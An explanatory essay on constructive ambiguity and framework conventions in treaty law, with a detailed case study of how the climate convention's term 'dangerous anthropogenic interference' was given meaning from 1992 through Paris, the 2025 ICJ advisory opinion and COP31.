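# Constructive ambiguity in framework conventions, and whether AI red lines could be agreed before they are defined

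## What constructive ambiguity and framework conventions are

Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use, in a treaty or other diplomatic text, of wording that disagreeing governments can all accept because each can read it in its own favour. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves the detailed rules to later instruments. Negotiators often use the two together. They can adopt a word without agreeing on what it means, then continue to argue about its meaning in a standing body that the convention sets up. Governments have made treaties on the climate, biological weapons and nuclear testing with central terms still unsettled. States might likewise agree to AI red lines, which are proposed international prohibitions on certain behaviours or uses of AI systems, before defining their terms.

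The standard example of constructive ambiguity is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted in November 1967, after the Six-Day War. The English text refers to Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which in that position means *the* occupied territories. The English wording arguably allowed Israel to keep some of the land it had captured, while the French wording required it to leave all of it, including East Jerusalem, the Gaza Strip, the Golan Heights and the West Bank.

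The mismatch between the French and English versions was deliberate. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, relies on the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who said that some delegates would accept the resolution only in its French version and others only in its English one. Without the mismatch, there would have been no resolution. De Lacharrière added that Israel had pressed hard for the ambiguity, which he saw as Israel's way of limiting a defeat.

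Byers also notes that when the two sides are evenly matched, an ambiguous text lets each report a victory to its own capital, then apply its own reading and carry that reading into the next round of talks. His main example is Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, on Iraq's weapons. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, warned of "serious consequences", and committed to meet and "consider" the situation if inspectors reported further failures. The British government argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended the Council's 1990 authorisation of force, that a material breach revived it, and that "consider" required the Council only to meet, not to vote again. Opponents of the war answered that the ceasefire had ended the 1990 authorisation, and that the Council had left out "all necessary means", the phrase it traditionally uses to authorise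 force.

Byers infers that the Council's members left the resolution ambiguous on purpose, since they spent eight weeks trying either to secure an authorisation or to deny one, and the final text still supported both arguments. According to press reports after the invasion, the French ambassador in Washington urged the Americans in February 2003 to drop the idea of a second resolution and rely on their own reading of the existing one, which supports that inference. The United States and Britain invaded four months after the vote. No court had jurisdiction to settle whose reading was correct, so the governments with troops in the region decided what the resolution meant in practice. Byers is still fairly sympathetic to the ambiguity, because he thinks a war was likely whatever the Council wrote and that the ambiguity protected the general rules on the use of force from worse harm. *Still agreeing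 to disagree* (2021), a sequel, also examines deliberate redundancies, contradictions and imprecisions in other Council resolutions on force.

### Four ways to leave a term open

People use "ambiguity" loosely for at least four different things, and it helps to keep them apart, because they need different repairs.

A phrase is ambiguous in the strict sense when it has a small number of distinct readings, as "territories" has in Resolution 242, and someone has to choose one. A phrase is vague when it has clear cases at either end of a scale and no sharp line between them. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, takes this distinction from linguistics. A typical vague phrase in climate texts is "as appropriate". In Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown*, an article on the language of climate talks, the former Tuvalu negotiator Ian Fry explains that when rich countries attach this phrase to a promise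 of money, the donor judges how much is due. "Dangerous anthropogenic interference", the phrase at the centre of the 1992 climate convention, is also vague. Fixing a vague term requires a threshold or a list rather than a choice between readings.

Another device is silence, where the text leaves out the disputed point. Susan Biniaz, for decades a lead climate negotiator for the United States, collected such devices in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016). Grist highlights one of them, "support shall be provided", which creates a duty without saying who must carry it out. Silence can also cover a whole question. In 1976 Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe in Uganda without Uganda's consent, and three years later states concluded a convention against hostage-taking. Byers recounts that developed countries wanted strong duties to cooperate, while developing countries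 feared that the treaty would license more raids. The final text neither grants nor denies a right to rescue hostages by force on another state's territory, and only reaffirms the principles of the UN Charter.

The fourth kind is deferred specification, in which the drafters acknowledge in the text that something is missing and assign someone to supply it. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol allowed rich countries to trade emission allowances and provided that the parties' regular meeting "shall define the relevant principles, modalities, rules and guidelines". Negotiators agreed on those rules at Marrakesh in 2001, and the parties formally adopted them in 2005, once the protocol was in force. Biniaz groups imprecision and postponement together as tools that "resolve" an issue by sidestepping it and let every party keep its position. The difference between them is large for anyone who later has to apply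 the treaty, though it probably feels small to the negotiators, because a text that only postpones an issue still contains an instruction to finish the work, and an imprecise one may not.

Real clauses mix these kinds of ambiguity. Under the climate convention, developed countries "should take the lead". IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history of the climate regime by a Canadian-based think tank, cites Biniaz for the point that states agreed on this without agreeing why. Some thought rich countries should lead because of their past emissions, others because they had the means. In 1992 both reasons applied to much the same countries. As poorer countries grow rich, the two reasons apply to increasingly different groups, so an ambiguity that caused no problems at signature can cause serious ones later.

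A less tidy example is Article 27(3)(b) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. It lets members refuse patents on plants, then requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system, and then orders a review of the provision four years after the WTO agreement takes effect. Byers thinks the contradiction was intentional and doubts that it was neutral. Once a dispute is written into a treaty, he argues, later talks focus on the text and the purpose of the treaty, and the purpose of TRIPS is to spread strong intellectual property rules. On his account, the states that wanted plant patents had gained an advantage for the next round. The review was due in 1999, and a quarter of a century later members had still not amended the provision, so the advantage, if it existed, has had little effect on the treaty text. But his warning applies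 to any term left open, because the surrounding treaty favors some later interpretations over others.

A term can also be general, covering a broad class, without being vague about what falls inside it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all analogous materials. Canfil argues that when a new technology arrives, vague terms lead interpreters to diverge, while general terms lead them to agree, because a new thing that is plainly a kind of gas falls under "gases". He tested this on 450 legal professionals, who each wrote an advisory brief on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology and competed for $25,000 in prizes for persuasiveness. The experiment varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was, and whether the client government badly wanted a permissive answer. General wording tended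 to produce agreement even when the technology was new and the client wanted a permissive answer.

This is evidence about how lawyers read and much less about how governments bargain. Canfil's historical cases help a little. States applied the Geneva Protocol, which is some 350 words long, to new gases for five decades. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention runs to over 200 pages, and its parties needed a formal change, which required Russia's cooperation, to add novichok nerve agents in 2019 to the schedule of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The two treaties differ less than this suggests, because the 1993 convention also has a general definition that covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, which included novichok from the start. If anything, this strengthens the argument for generality, since the broad clause covered the new agents before the itemised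 list did.

### The framework convention

No treaty or court has fixed a legal definition of a framework convention. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, treats it as a two-step approach, which states have used mainly for environmental problems. The parties first agree on a general treaty, then on protocols, which are later, more detailed treaties that fill in what the first left open. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of whether AI should have such a convention, define it in nearly the same way, as a convention whose obligations and implementation mechanisms start out underspecified and are later specified in protocols.

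Matz-Lück writes that the first treaty typically sets out the aims of the regime, broad commitments for the parties, and a general system of governance. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 has all three. Its stated aim is to protect present and future generations from the consequences of tobacco. Its broad commitments include a duty on every party to run a national tobacco control strategy, though each party largely decides what its strategy contains. The convention also sets up a Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of a treaty's member states, which can adopt protocols. In 2012 the COP adopted a protocol on the illicit tobacco trade, which came into force in 2018, fifteen years after the convention. Fewer than half of the convention's parties have joined it.

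Not every treaty called a framework convention works this way. The Council of Europe's 1995 Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities has no protocols, and it does not define "national minority" because, according to its explanatory report, no definition could win the support of all member states. A number of governments then filed declarations listing the groups to which they would apply the treaty. A committee of experts reviews how governments apply it and publishes opinions, which they may decline to follow. Each party therefore decided separately what the central term meant, as one should expect when a treaty leaves a term open and has no agreed way to define it later.

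The best case for signing such an agreement comes from the legal scholar Richard Bilder, whom Byers quotes. Even an ambiguous written agreement sets up an institution and fixes the limits of the next negotiation. Waiting is risky because interests become clearer over time and positions harden, so a deal that was possible while interests were unclear may become impossible. Villalobos and Maas, however, observe that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They favour a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations wherever states already agree.

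### How an open term gets a meaning later

States have five main routes. They differ in whom the result binds and in how many states have to say yes.

| Route | Whom it binds | Usual decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The states that ratify it | Consensus or a large majority to adopt the text; each state then decides whether to join |
| Amendment | The states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise | Consensus or a large majority to adopt; then ratification by a set share of the parties |
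| Change to an annex | Under many treaties, every party that does not object in time | A qualified majority, or the absence of objections |
| COP decision | No one in strict law, unless the treaty gives the COP that power | Usually consensus |
| Court ruling | The states in the case | A majority of the judges, once the states concerned have accepted the court's jurisdiction |

Adopting a text and being bound by it are separate events. Under Article 9 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as summarised by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state that loses the vote can stay out of the treaty and has no obligations under it. Protocols to the tobacco convention follow a similar process. The COP must try for consensus, but if that fails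 it may adopt a protocol by a vote of three quarters of the parties present and voting, and the protocol binds only those that ratify it.

Where a treaty has annexes, amending them is the fastest way to change its rules, because governments that don't object are treated as consenting. The 1946 whaling convention, for example, keeps its catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. Three quarters of the members voting can change it, and the change binds every government that does not object within 90 days.

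COP decisions are hard to classify. The legal scholar Germelmann sees them as a rudimentary kind of secondary legislation, most developed in environmental law, where treaties have entrusted rule-making to the parties' meetings. Their force depends on each treaty. They often require consensus, which in the climate talks means that all 198 parties have to go along, and Fry complained to Grist that this requirement produces the slippery wording. A body that needs consensus to define an open term can easily adopt another one instead.

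It also matters who has to start the process. Canfil explains that if an existing rule already covers a new technology, states without the technology can accuse states that have it of a breach. If the rule does not cover it, the states that want a restriction have to persuade the leading states to negotiate again, and the leading states can demand concessions in return. A state that expects to be ahead therefore has a reason to keep a term narrow or the closing procedure slow.

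### Article 31(3) and the limit on majorities

There is a way to settle a meaning without any new treaty. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention contains the general rule of interpretation. An interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, taking the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 31(3) the interpreter must also take into account:

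- (a) any subsequent agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application;
- (b) any subsequent practice in applying the treaty that establishes their agreement on its interpretation;
- (c) any other relevant rules of international law that apply between them.

For open terms, (a) and (b) do the work. The parties made the treaty, so they can later clarify together what it means.

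Constructive ambiguity is hard to reconcile with the theory behind this rule. Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, argues that all treaty interpretation looks for the parties' common intention, and he cites Judge Stephen Schwebel of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for the point that an intention held by only one party does not count. But parties who agreed to disagree had no common intention on the disputed point. Bjorge, however, defines intention as whatever the accepted means of interpretation yield when properly applied, rather than what the negotiators actually had in mind, and he ranks the parties' general purpose above their detailed expectations. He concedes that this definition is close to circular. It does describe what courts do, though. In 2009, for example, the ICJ interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa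 Rica navigation rights on the San Juan River for "commerce". Nicaragua wanted to limit the word to trade in goods. The Court held that it now included carrying tourists, because parties who choose a generic term for a treaty without an end date must expect its meaning to develop.

A COP decision can count as a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3), according to conclusions completed in 2018 by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's expert body for codifying international law. It counts in so far as it expresses agreement in substance between the parties about what the treaty means, regardless of its form or the procedure used to adopt it. Adoption by consensus may be enough, but it does not prove agreement, since a delegation can let a decision pass without accepting its interpretation of the treaty. Interpreters must weigh a subsequent agreement even if it is not legally binding.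 The ILC also warned that COP decisions often just offer a range of practical options for carrying out a treaty. It presumed that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret their treaty, not change it, so they can use a subsequent agreement to choose among a term's possible meanings but would have trouble using it to go further.

The ICJ had already shown where the limit lies, in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" but does not define scientific research. Japan had used the exception for a large Antarctic programme. Australia sued in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. The International Whaling Commission, in which every party has a vote, had passed resolutions discouraging lethal methods, and both countries argued that these should guide how the Court read the exception. The Court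 held that many of the resolutions were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one, because they had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's. Resolutions adopted by consensus could bear on interpretation, but the relevant ones only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods would be enough, and did not require them to use lethal methods only as a last resort.

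So a majority cannot impose an interpretation of a treaty on a party that objects, unless the treaty gives it that power. This seriously constrains any plan to sign first and define later. Australia still won, by twelve votes to four. The Court declined to define scientific research in general terms and asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It found they were not and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan began a smaller Antarctic programme under new permits in 2015 and left the convention in 2019.

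### Four questions for every case

We can describe how a treaty dealt with an open term by answering four questions. What did the drafters leave open, and was it an ambiguity, a vague line, a silence or a task they delegated? Who could settle it, and by what vote? How long did that take from the adoption of the text? What was the interim rule, meaning what a state had to do or avoid while the term had no agreed meaning?

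The last question is the easiest to overlook. Canfil cites the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 judgment, under which states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. If a treaty has no interim rule, that default applies to any conduct the disputed term might cover, which favours states that want the term to stay unsettled. The whaling convention, for example, left "scientific research" undefined. Three quarters of the members could have tightened the Schedule, subject to objections, and the ICJ could rule once a dispute reached it, but the first judgment on the term came 68 years after the convention. Until then, each government issued its own permits and decided for itself what counted as science.

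## The climate convention and "dangerous anthropogenic interference"

The parties to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change took more than eighteen years to put a number on its central term, "dangerous anthropogenic interference". This was faster than in the whaling case, and the Conference of the Parties (COP) set the number itself, without a lawsuit. For a long period before that, some of the most important governments preferred not to discuss the matter at all.

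The term appears in Article 2, which sets the convention's "ultimate objective" of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Anthropogenic means caused by people. A second sentence adds that the world should reach this level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to stay secure, and for economic development to continue sustainably.

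### Article 2, phrase by phrase

The objective in Article 2 applies to the convention and to "any related legal instruments that the Conference of the Parties may adopt", which includes every later treaty under the convention. But "may" creates no duty to adopt anything, and nothing in Article 2 requires the COP to choose a level. The article has no counterpart to the "shall define" in Kyoto's emissions-trading clause. The closest provision, Article 7, requires the COP to re-examine the parties' obligations periodically in the light of the objective. Nevertheless, *UNFCCC Article 2* (2007), a passage in the fourth assessment report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), calls interpretation of the article "ultimately the obligation" of the COP.

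The parties have to stabilise concentrations, not emissions. A concentration is the stock of gas in the air, usually given in parts per million (ppm), and emissions are the flow that adds to it. If emissions hold steady, the concentration keeps rising, as a bath keeps filling under a steady tap. The IPCC noted in 1990 that emissions would have to fall by 60 per cent or more to hold the concentration of carbon dioxide at its 1990 level. Politicians confused the two quantities for years, which complicated climate policy until the convention was complete. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk's history of the clause, *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a group of American senators asked in 1986 for a study of how to stabilise emissions, although John Chafee, the senator leading the effort, cared about concentrations.

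The word "dangerous" is vague, and the convention defines neither it nor "interference". Article 1 does define "climate system", "greenhouse gases" and "adverse effects of climate change", the last as changes with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, on social and economic systems, or on human health and welfare. The IPCC reads this definition, together with the conditions in Article 2's second sentence, as guidance on which kinds of damage count. But neither the definition nor the conditions specify how much damage counts, or whose. For example, a rise in sea level that submerged an atoll state would be a catastrophe for its citizens but would barely affect world output.

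The word "anthropogenic" limits the objective to human influence, but climate also varies naturally, so a concentration that does little harm in a cool decade might do a good deal of harm in a warm one. Oppenheimer and Petsonk thought that this problem was critical for deciding what is dangerous and that hardly anyone had studied it.

Read strictly, the three conditions in the second sentence govern only how fast the world must reach the safe level, not what that level is, but most interpreters use them as tests of danger. The conditions also favour different limits. Forests and coral reefs adapt slowly, so the condition on ecosystems favours a strict one. The condition on economic development is strictly ambiguous, in a clause that is otherwise only vague. It could mean that damage from climate change must not stop development or that climate policy must not, so a government worried about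 floods and a government worried about fuel prices could both sign it.

### How the wording came about

Article 2 began as a Dutch idea. In the late 1980s the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, an expert panel under two UN agencies and the international council of scientific unions, proposed that warming should not exceed a tenth of a degree Celsius per decade. It based the figure on how quickly forests and coastlines could adjust. The Dutch government adopted this approach and wanted quantitative limits. At a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in November 1989, it proposed stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations to keep climate change "within tolerable limits", and most negotiators agreed. Some wanted assurance that economies would not suffer, so the conference added words about sustainable economic activity. The Noordwijk Declaration left the limits to the IPCC, which was to report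 on the options for staying within them.

In June 1990, an IPCC working group with an American chair suggested a framework convention modeled on the 1985 ozone treaty, and asked whether it should contain specific goals for emissions or for concentrations. Five months later, the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva issued a declaration that used nearly the convention's final wording, including the word "dangerous".

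Oppenheimer and Petsonk credit the Austrian delegation with proposing that formula. Austria had hosted the conference that concluded the ozone treaty, and its delegates knew that neither the treaty nor its protocol set a measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere. They thought this was a mistake, because such a goal would have constrained later bargaining over interim targets. Austria was not yet in the European Community, so it could also act faster than the Dutch, who had to coordinate with other member states. In 1991 Austria proposed to the committee drafting the climate treaty that concentrations should stabilize at a level that "minimizes risks to ecosystems, ecological processes, and climatic conditions" essential to life. Negotiators combined this with the Noordwijk and Geneva texts and adopted the result in May 1992.

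Oddly, the delegation that wanted a measurable goal proposed one that included no measurement. The best explanation is probably that the drafters, as Oppenheimer and Petsonk write, "deferred selecting a numerical value and timetable". This is believable because the first simulations in which emissions and climate both changed over time had appeared only in 1988, so little information existed about where different emission paths would lead. Oppenheimer and Petsonk also mention no government proposing a number for Article 2 that others then weakened.

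The record on the test for danger looks more like constructive ambiguity. Robert Reinstein, a former American negotiator, recalled that the people who wanted a purely economic test "lost" when negotiators left the weighing of costs out of Article 2. Daniel Bodansky, a former State Department lawyer who wrote an early commentary on the convention, thought the text was neutral between preventing climate change and adapting to it, so a change people can adapt to might count as benign. The two men thus disagreed about what the negotiators had settled. None of this is strong evidence of intent, since much of the history rests on a few interviews conducted a decade after the negotiations. The evidence of intent is firmer for Article 4, which gave industrialised countries the "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. That wording is soft because the United States insisted on it.

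### Kyoto came before any definition

The parties acted before they had defined "dangerous". At their first COP, in Berlin in 1995, they reviewed the non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels and concluded that it was inadequate to achieve the convention's objective. They could agree on this without a definition because every threshold anyone had seriously proposed would have required more. People who disagree about where a vague term draws the line can still agree that something is on the wrong side of it. Ministers did much the same in Geneva in 1996, when they declared that a continued rise in greenhouse gas concentrations would lead to dangerous interference, again without naming a figure.

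The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed from the Berlin decision. As a "related legal instrument", it shares the convention's objective in Article 2, which its preamble cites. It required 37 industrialised and ex-communist states and the European Union to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Negotiators arrived at that figure mainly by asking what was politically and economically feasible. Article 2 had some influence through the idea of a "safe corridor", a set of emission paths that would keep a low final concentration possible. European scientists had pressed this idea on governments before the conference. But no step in the negotiation derived the 5 per cent target from a definition of danger, and states did not agree on what the binding targets were meant to achieve until thirteen years later.

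### The search for a meaning

The IPCC was the obvious body to define "dangerous", but it declined to do so. Its third assessment report, in 2001, held that science could supply evidence for such decisions, but that the decisions "are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". A 2004 concept paper by Anand Patwardhan, Stephen Schneider and Serguei Semenov, reprinted in an account of this work by the IPCC (2009), distinguishes more exactly between estimating the probability of a harm, which is a scientific task, and choosing which risks to accept, which is a political one outside the panel's mandate.

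In place of a definition the 2001 report offered five "reasons for concern":

- threats to unique ecosystems and species, such as coral reefs;
- more extreme weather, such as droughts and floods;
- harm concentrated in particular regions, such as the flooding of small islands;
- net harm to the world as a whole;
- large and abrupt changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

A chart accompanying the list showed how each risk grows with temperature. The 2007 report kept the five categories and found the concerns stronger than before, with some risks setting in at lower temperatures. Oppenheimer and Petsonk call the scheme a watershed. The scheme organised the argument but left open which of the five risks, at what severity, would make interference dangerous.

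They also explain why governments would find that question hard. States might agree most easily on the largest and least reversible harms, even if these are uncertain, or on the harms that are most certain and closest, but the two groups hardly overlap. Estimates of the warming around Antarctica that would destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C above 1990 levels, and estimates of when the collapse might begin ranged from a century to millennia. Coral bleaching had already started, but its economic costs fall on fishing and tourism in a limited number of places, which may be too few to support a worldwide consensus. Hunger, malaria and water shortage affect hundreds of millions of people, but the number at risk rises gradually with temperature, without a jump that negotiators could use to set a limit. Physical thresholds do provide such points, but nobody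 knows exactly where they are, and laboratory experiments suggest that groups cooperate much less well when the position of a threshold is uncertain.

Politics made this worse. Around 2002 the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and China objected to any discussion of Article 2 that might lead to limits on their own emissions. American negotiators joined them and called the discussion "premature", although President George W. Bush had reaffirmed the long-term objective that year. Neither the Delhi Declaration of 2002 nor any decision of the Milan COP in 2003 mentions the article. Governments with otherwise opposed interests shared an interest in leaving "dangerous anthropogenic interference" undefined, because any number would have implied a global emissions budget, which they would then have had to divide.

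People outside the negotiations proposed many numbers for what would count as dangerous interference. Oppenheimer and Petsonk list many of them, and the IPCC's *What is dangerous interference with the climate system?* (2007) adds several later ones.

| Who proposed it | Limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| William Nordhaus, economist, 1979 | 2°C | About the warmest sustained climate of the past 10,000 years or so |
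| Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, 1990 | 1°C or 2°C in total | Coral reefs, ecosystems, the risk of sudden changes |
| American ecologists, 1997 | 1°C over the next century; 450 ppm of carbon dioxide | Vulnerable ecosystems |
| European Commission (informally), 1990s | 2°C; 550 ppm of all greenhouse gases combined | "Safe corridor" studies |
| BP, 2003 | About 500 to 550 ppm | Serious harm to societies or the environment |
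| EU heads of government, 2005 | 2°C above pre-industrial levels | The convention's objective |
| James Hansen and colleagues, 2006 | 1°C above the level of 2000 | Sea level and extinctions |
| Stern Review for the British government, 2006 | Below 550 ppm of all greenhouse gases combined | The most harmful economic consequences |

The proposals are closer together than they look. Hansen measured warming from 2000, when the world had already warmed by more than half a degree, so his limit is not far below the European one. A ceiling of 550 ppm for all greenhouse gases combined allows considerably less than 550 ppm of carbon dioxide. Some of the figures were also tentative. Nordhaus called his own proposed standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not certain he had got even the direction of the desired change right.

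By the mid-2000s experts had narrowed the range considerably, but the parties had not agreed on a definition. Ott, Klepper and colleagues (2004), in *Reasoning Goals of Climate Protection*, a study for Germany's environment agency, described the goal as widely accepted but unspecified. *Setting a Long Term Climate Objective*, a paper from the same period by the British think tank IPPR, called a definition urgent, ten years after the convention took effect. While the parties delayed, carbon dioxide rose from about 356 ppm in 1992 to about 390 ppm in 2010, which brought the strictest proposals steadily closer to unattainable.

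### Copenhagen, Cancún, Paris

Oppenheimer and Petsonk had predicted that the impetus would come from outside the formal talks, and they were largely right. The European Union adopted 2°C as its own position. In July 2009 the leaders of the G8 and the other major economies recognised a "scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C. The figure reached the COP only after that.

In Copenhagen in December 2009, the leaders of some two dozen countries negotiated a short accord that explicitly linked the 2°C limit to the objective in Article 2. At the full meeting, a handful of states, including Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, refused to accept it. Some objected that a small group had written the text without them, and small island states wanted a limit of 1.5°C. The COP could only "take note" of the accord, so it did not have the standing of a decision.

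A year later in Cancún, the COP did adopt the number. Its decision of 11 December 2010 recognises the need for deep cuts in emissions to hold warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. This came eighteen years and seven months after the convention was adopted on 9 May 1992. In return for the island states' support, the COP also promised to review whether the goal was strict enough, and named 1.5°C as the alternative.

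The review ran from 2013 to 2015. More than 70 experts answered government delegates' questions in a series of meetings. The resulting report rejected the idea of 2°C as a guardrail within which the world would be safe, because serious harm was already occurring at lower temperatures. It recommended treating 2°C as an upper limit, a line of defence that governments should push as low as possible, but noted that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

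In the Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015, the parties aim at *holding* warming to "well below" 2°C and at *pursuing efforts* to limit it to 1.5°C. This answer to what counts as "dangerous" interference came twenty-three years and seven months after the adoption of Article 2, and it was itself constructively ambiguous, since an island state could call 1.5°C the goal while an oil exporter called it an aspiration.

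### Why one country can block a definition

The parties interpret Article 2 by consensus by default, because they have never agreed on a voting rule. The convention required the first COP to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, including the majorities needed for particular decisions. In Berlin in 1995 the parties could not agree on the rule about voting, because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority decisions on matters of substance. Every COP since has applied the draft rules without that one, and adopting a voting rule would still require consensus. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to allow votes by a three-quarters majority as a last resort, but the parties have not accepted the proposal.

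The convention permits amendments to its own text by a three-quarters vote, so in theory a large majority could write a number into Article 2. But the states whose emissions the majority most wanted to limit could decline to accept the amendment.

In practice, there is consensus if the chair judges that no objection is firm enough to prevent a decision. Half a dozen objections stopped the adoption of the Copenhagen accord. At Cancún, only Bolivia objected, arguing that 2°C was far too lax. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican president of the meeting, declared the decision adopted anyway, on the ground that consensus does not give a single country a veto. She would probably have found it harder to overrule a powerful state.

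The most recent COP shows how unreliable the procedure is even after the parties have agreed on a numerical limit. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the meeting in Antalya, Türkiye, ended in late November without an overarching agreement. The final draft acknowledged that warming would overshoot 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of naming fossil fuels, and that no climate COP had ended this way since Copenhagen. The meeting's president confirmed that the parties had not adopted the texts, in remarks carried by Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to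 agree climate deal in chaotic finale*.

Although COP31 ended with "no deal", Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) lists decisions that the parties adopted on separate agenda items, including a three-year extension of a work programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition. A draft decision on cutting emissions failed after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected. RMF24's Polish report *Fiasko szczytu klimatycznego* notes that earlier decisions stay in force, so the temperature goals stand.

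Antalya also produced a small new example of an open term. A year earlier, the parties had promised to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, without specifying a baseline. They tried to agree on one at COP31 but could not. According to Mail & Guardian, the commitment remains, but there is no clear way to track progress towards it.

### Do the temperature goals define Article 2 or replace it?

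Converting a temperature limit into a greenhouse gas concentration requires knowing how strongly the climate responds to those gases, and scientists can give only a range. A limit of 2°C therefore corresponds to a range of possible concentrations, and no COP has picked a level from it. Oppenheimer and Petsonk had argued for a concentration on practical as well as legal grounds. Concentration fluctuates less than temperature and rises before the warming arrives, so a regulator watching it gets an earlier warning. The parties chose temperature anyway, and one could conclude that they quietly replaced the 1992 objective with a different one.

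The International Court of Justice rejected that conclusion in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the UN General Assembly. The Court called the Paris goals an "important concretization" of the convention's objective. It held that because the 1992 treaty is a framework convention with general obligations, later decisions and agreements "interpret or give substance to" those obligations and do not modify them. The objective in Article 2 is also the object and purpose of the Paris Agreement, and the temperature goal is a means of achieving it.

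The ruling fits what the parties wrote, ­and it has a consequence that the word "definition" would hide.

If the temperature goals are only a means to the convention's objective, warming below them may still be dangerous, and Article 2 could later require a stricter limit. At Cancún and Paris, the parties agreed on a working limit on warming, but they did not declare any temperature safe or define "dangerous".

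The Court also decided which of the two Paris temperature figures takes priority. The parties to the Paris Agreement resolved at Glasgow in 2021 to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C, and repeated this in Dubai in 2023. The Court treated both decisions as subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, and concluded that 1.5°C is now the "agreed primary temperature goal". Just Security, a legal commentary site, reads this as 1.5°C superseding 2°C, which slightly overstates the ruling because the 2°C limit is still in the treaty. The Court's conclusion is also open to question, because the Glasgow decision repeated the treaty's cautious phrase "pursue efforts", and some governments may have thought they were restating the compromise of 2015, not resolving it. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, but Carbon Brief, in its guide *ICJ*, expects this one to matter when vulnerable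 countries seek compensation in court.

The Glasgow and Dubai decisions came from the parties to the Paris Agreement, which not every party to the 1992 convention has joined. These decisions can be used to interpret the Paris Agreement, but they are weaker evidence of what all the convention's parties think Article 2 means. The Cancún decision, despite Bolivia's objection, and a 2015 decision of the convention's own COP are better evidence. The 2015 decision closed the expert review by adopting the Paris formula in light of the convention's objective.

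The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal is a number, but the agreement does not say which years count as pre-industrial or over how many years to average. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above the average for 1850 to 1900, and 2025, the latest full year, at about 1.44°C. Scientists usually judge the goal against an average of about twenty years, so one year above 1.5°C does not breach it. Little margin remains, though. RMF24 reports that the UN Environment Programme confirmed in October 2026 that warming will pass 1.5°C. The programme projects 2.8°C this century, according to Olive Oil Times.

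### An objective is not a prohibition

If the world passes 1.5°C, or reaches a level that everyone calls dangerous, no state will have broken Article 2. The article describes a condition of the atmosphere that the parties want to bring about together, and no single country's emissions determine whether they succeed. The International Court of Justice said that the rest of the convention has to be read in light of the objective in Article 2, and that the Paris temperature goal is addressed "to all parties as a whole".

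A state can break its individual duties under the treaties. Article 4 of the convention requires each party to publish an inventory of its emissions and run a national programme to limit climate change. Kyoto set a target for each listed state, and the Court noted that missing it may be an internationally wrongful act. Canada, which was far above its Kyoto target, announced its withdrawal from the protocol in 2011. No government has had to leave the convention because it breached Article 2.

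These individual duties were the interim rule while "dangerous" had no agreed meaning. They were weak, but governments could carry them out and check on one another without knowing where danger begins. This is largely why the convention could function for eighteen years with its central term undefined.

An objective can still acquire legal force through the duties around it. Each party to the Paris Agreement writes its own climate plan, a "nationally determined contribution", and some governments told the Court that the content was up to them. The Court disagreed, holding that a plan must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, that parties must exercise stringent due diligence in preparing it, and that the standard varies with a country's past emissions and level of development. A state that submits a plan as a formality may be acting wrongfully, but one that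 uses all the means at its disposal is not, even if the world misses the goal. The temperature goal agreed in Cancún and revised in Paris thus became part of a test for each state's conduct, thirty-three years after Article 2 was adopted.

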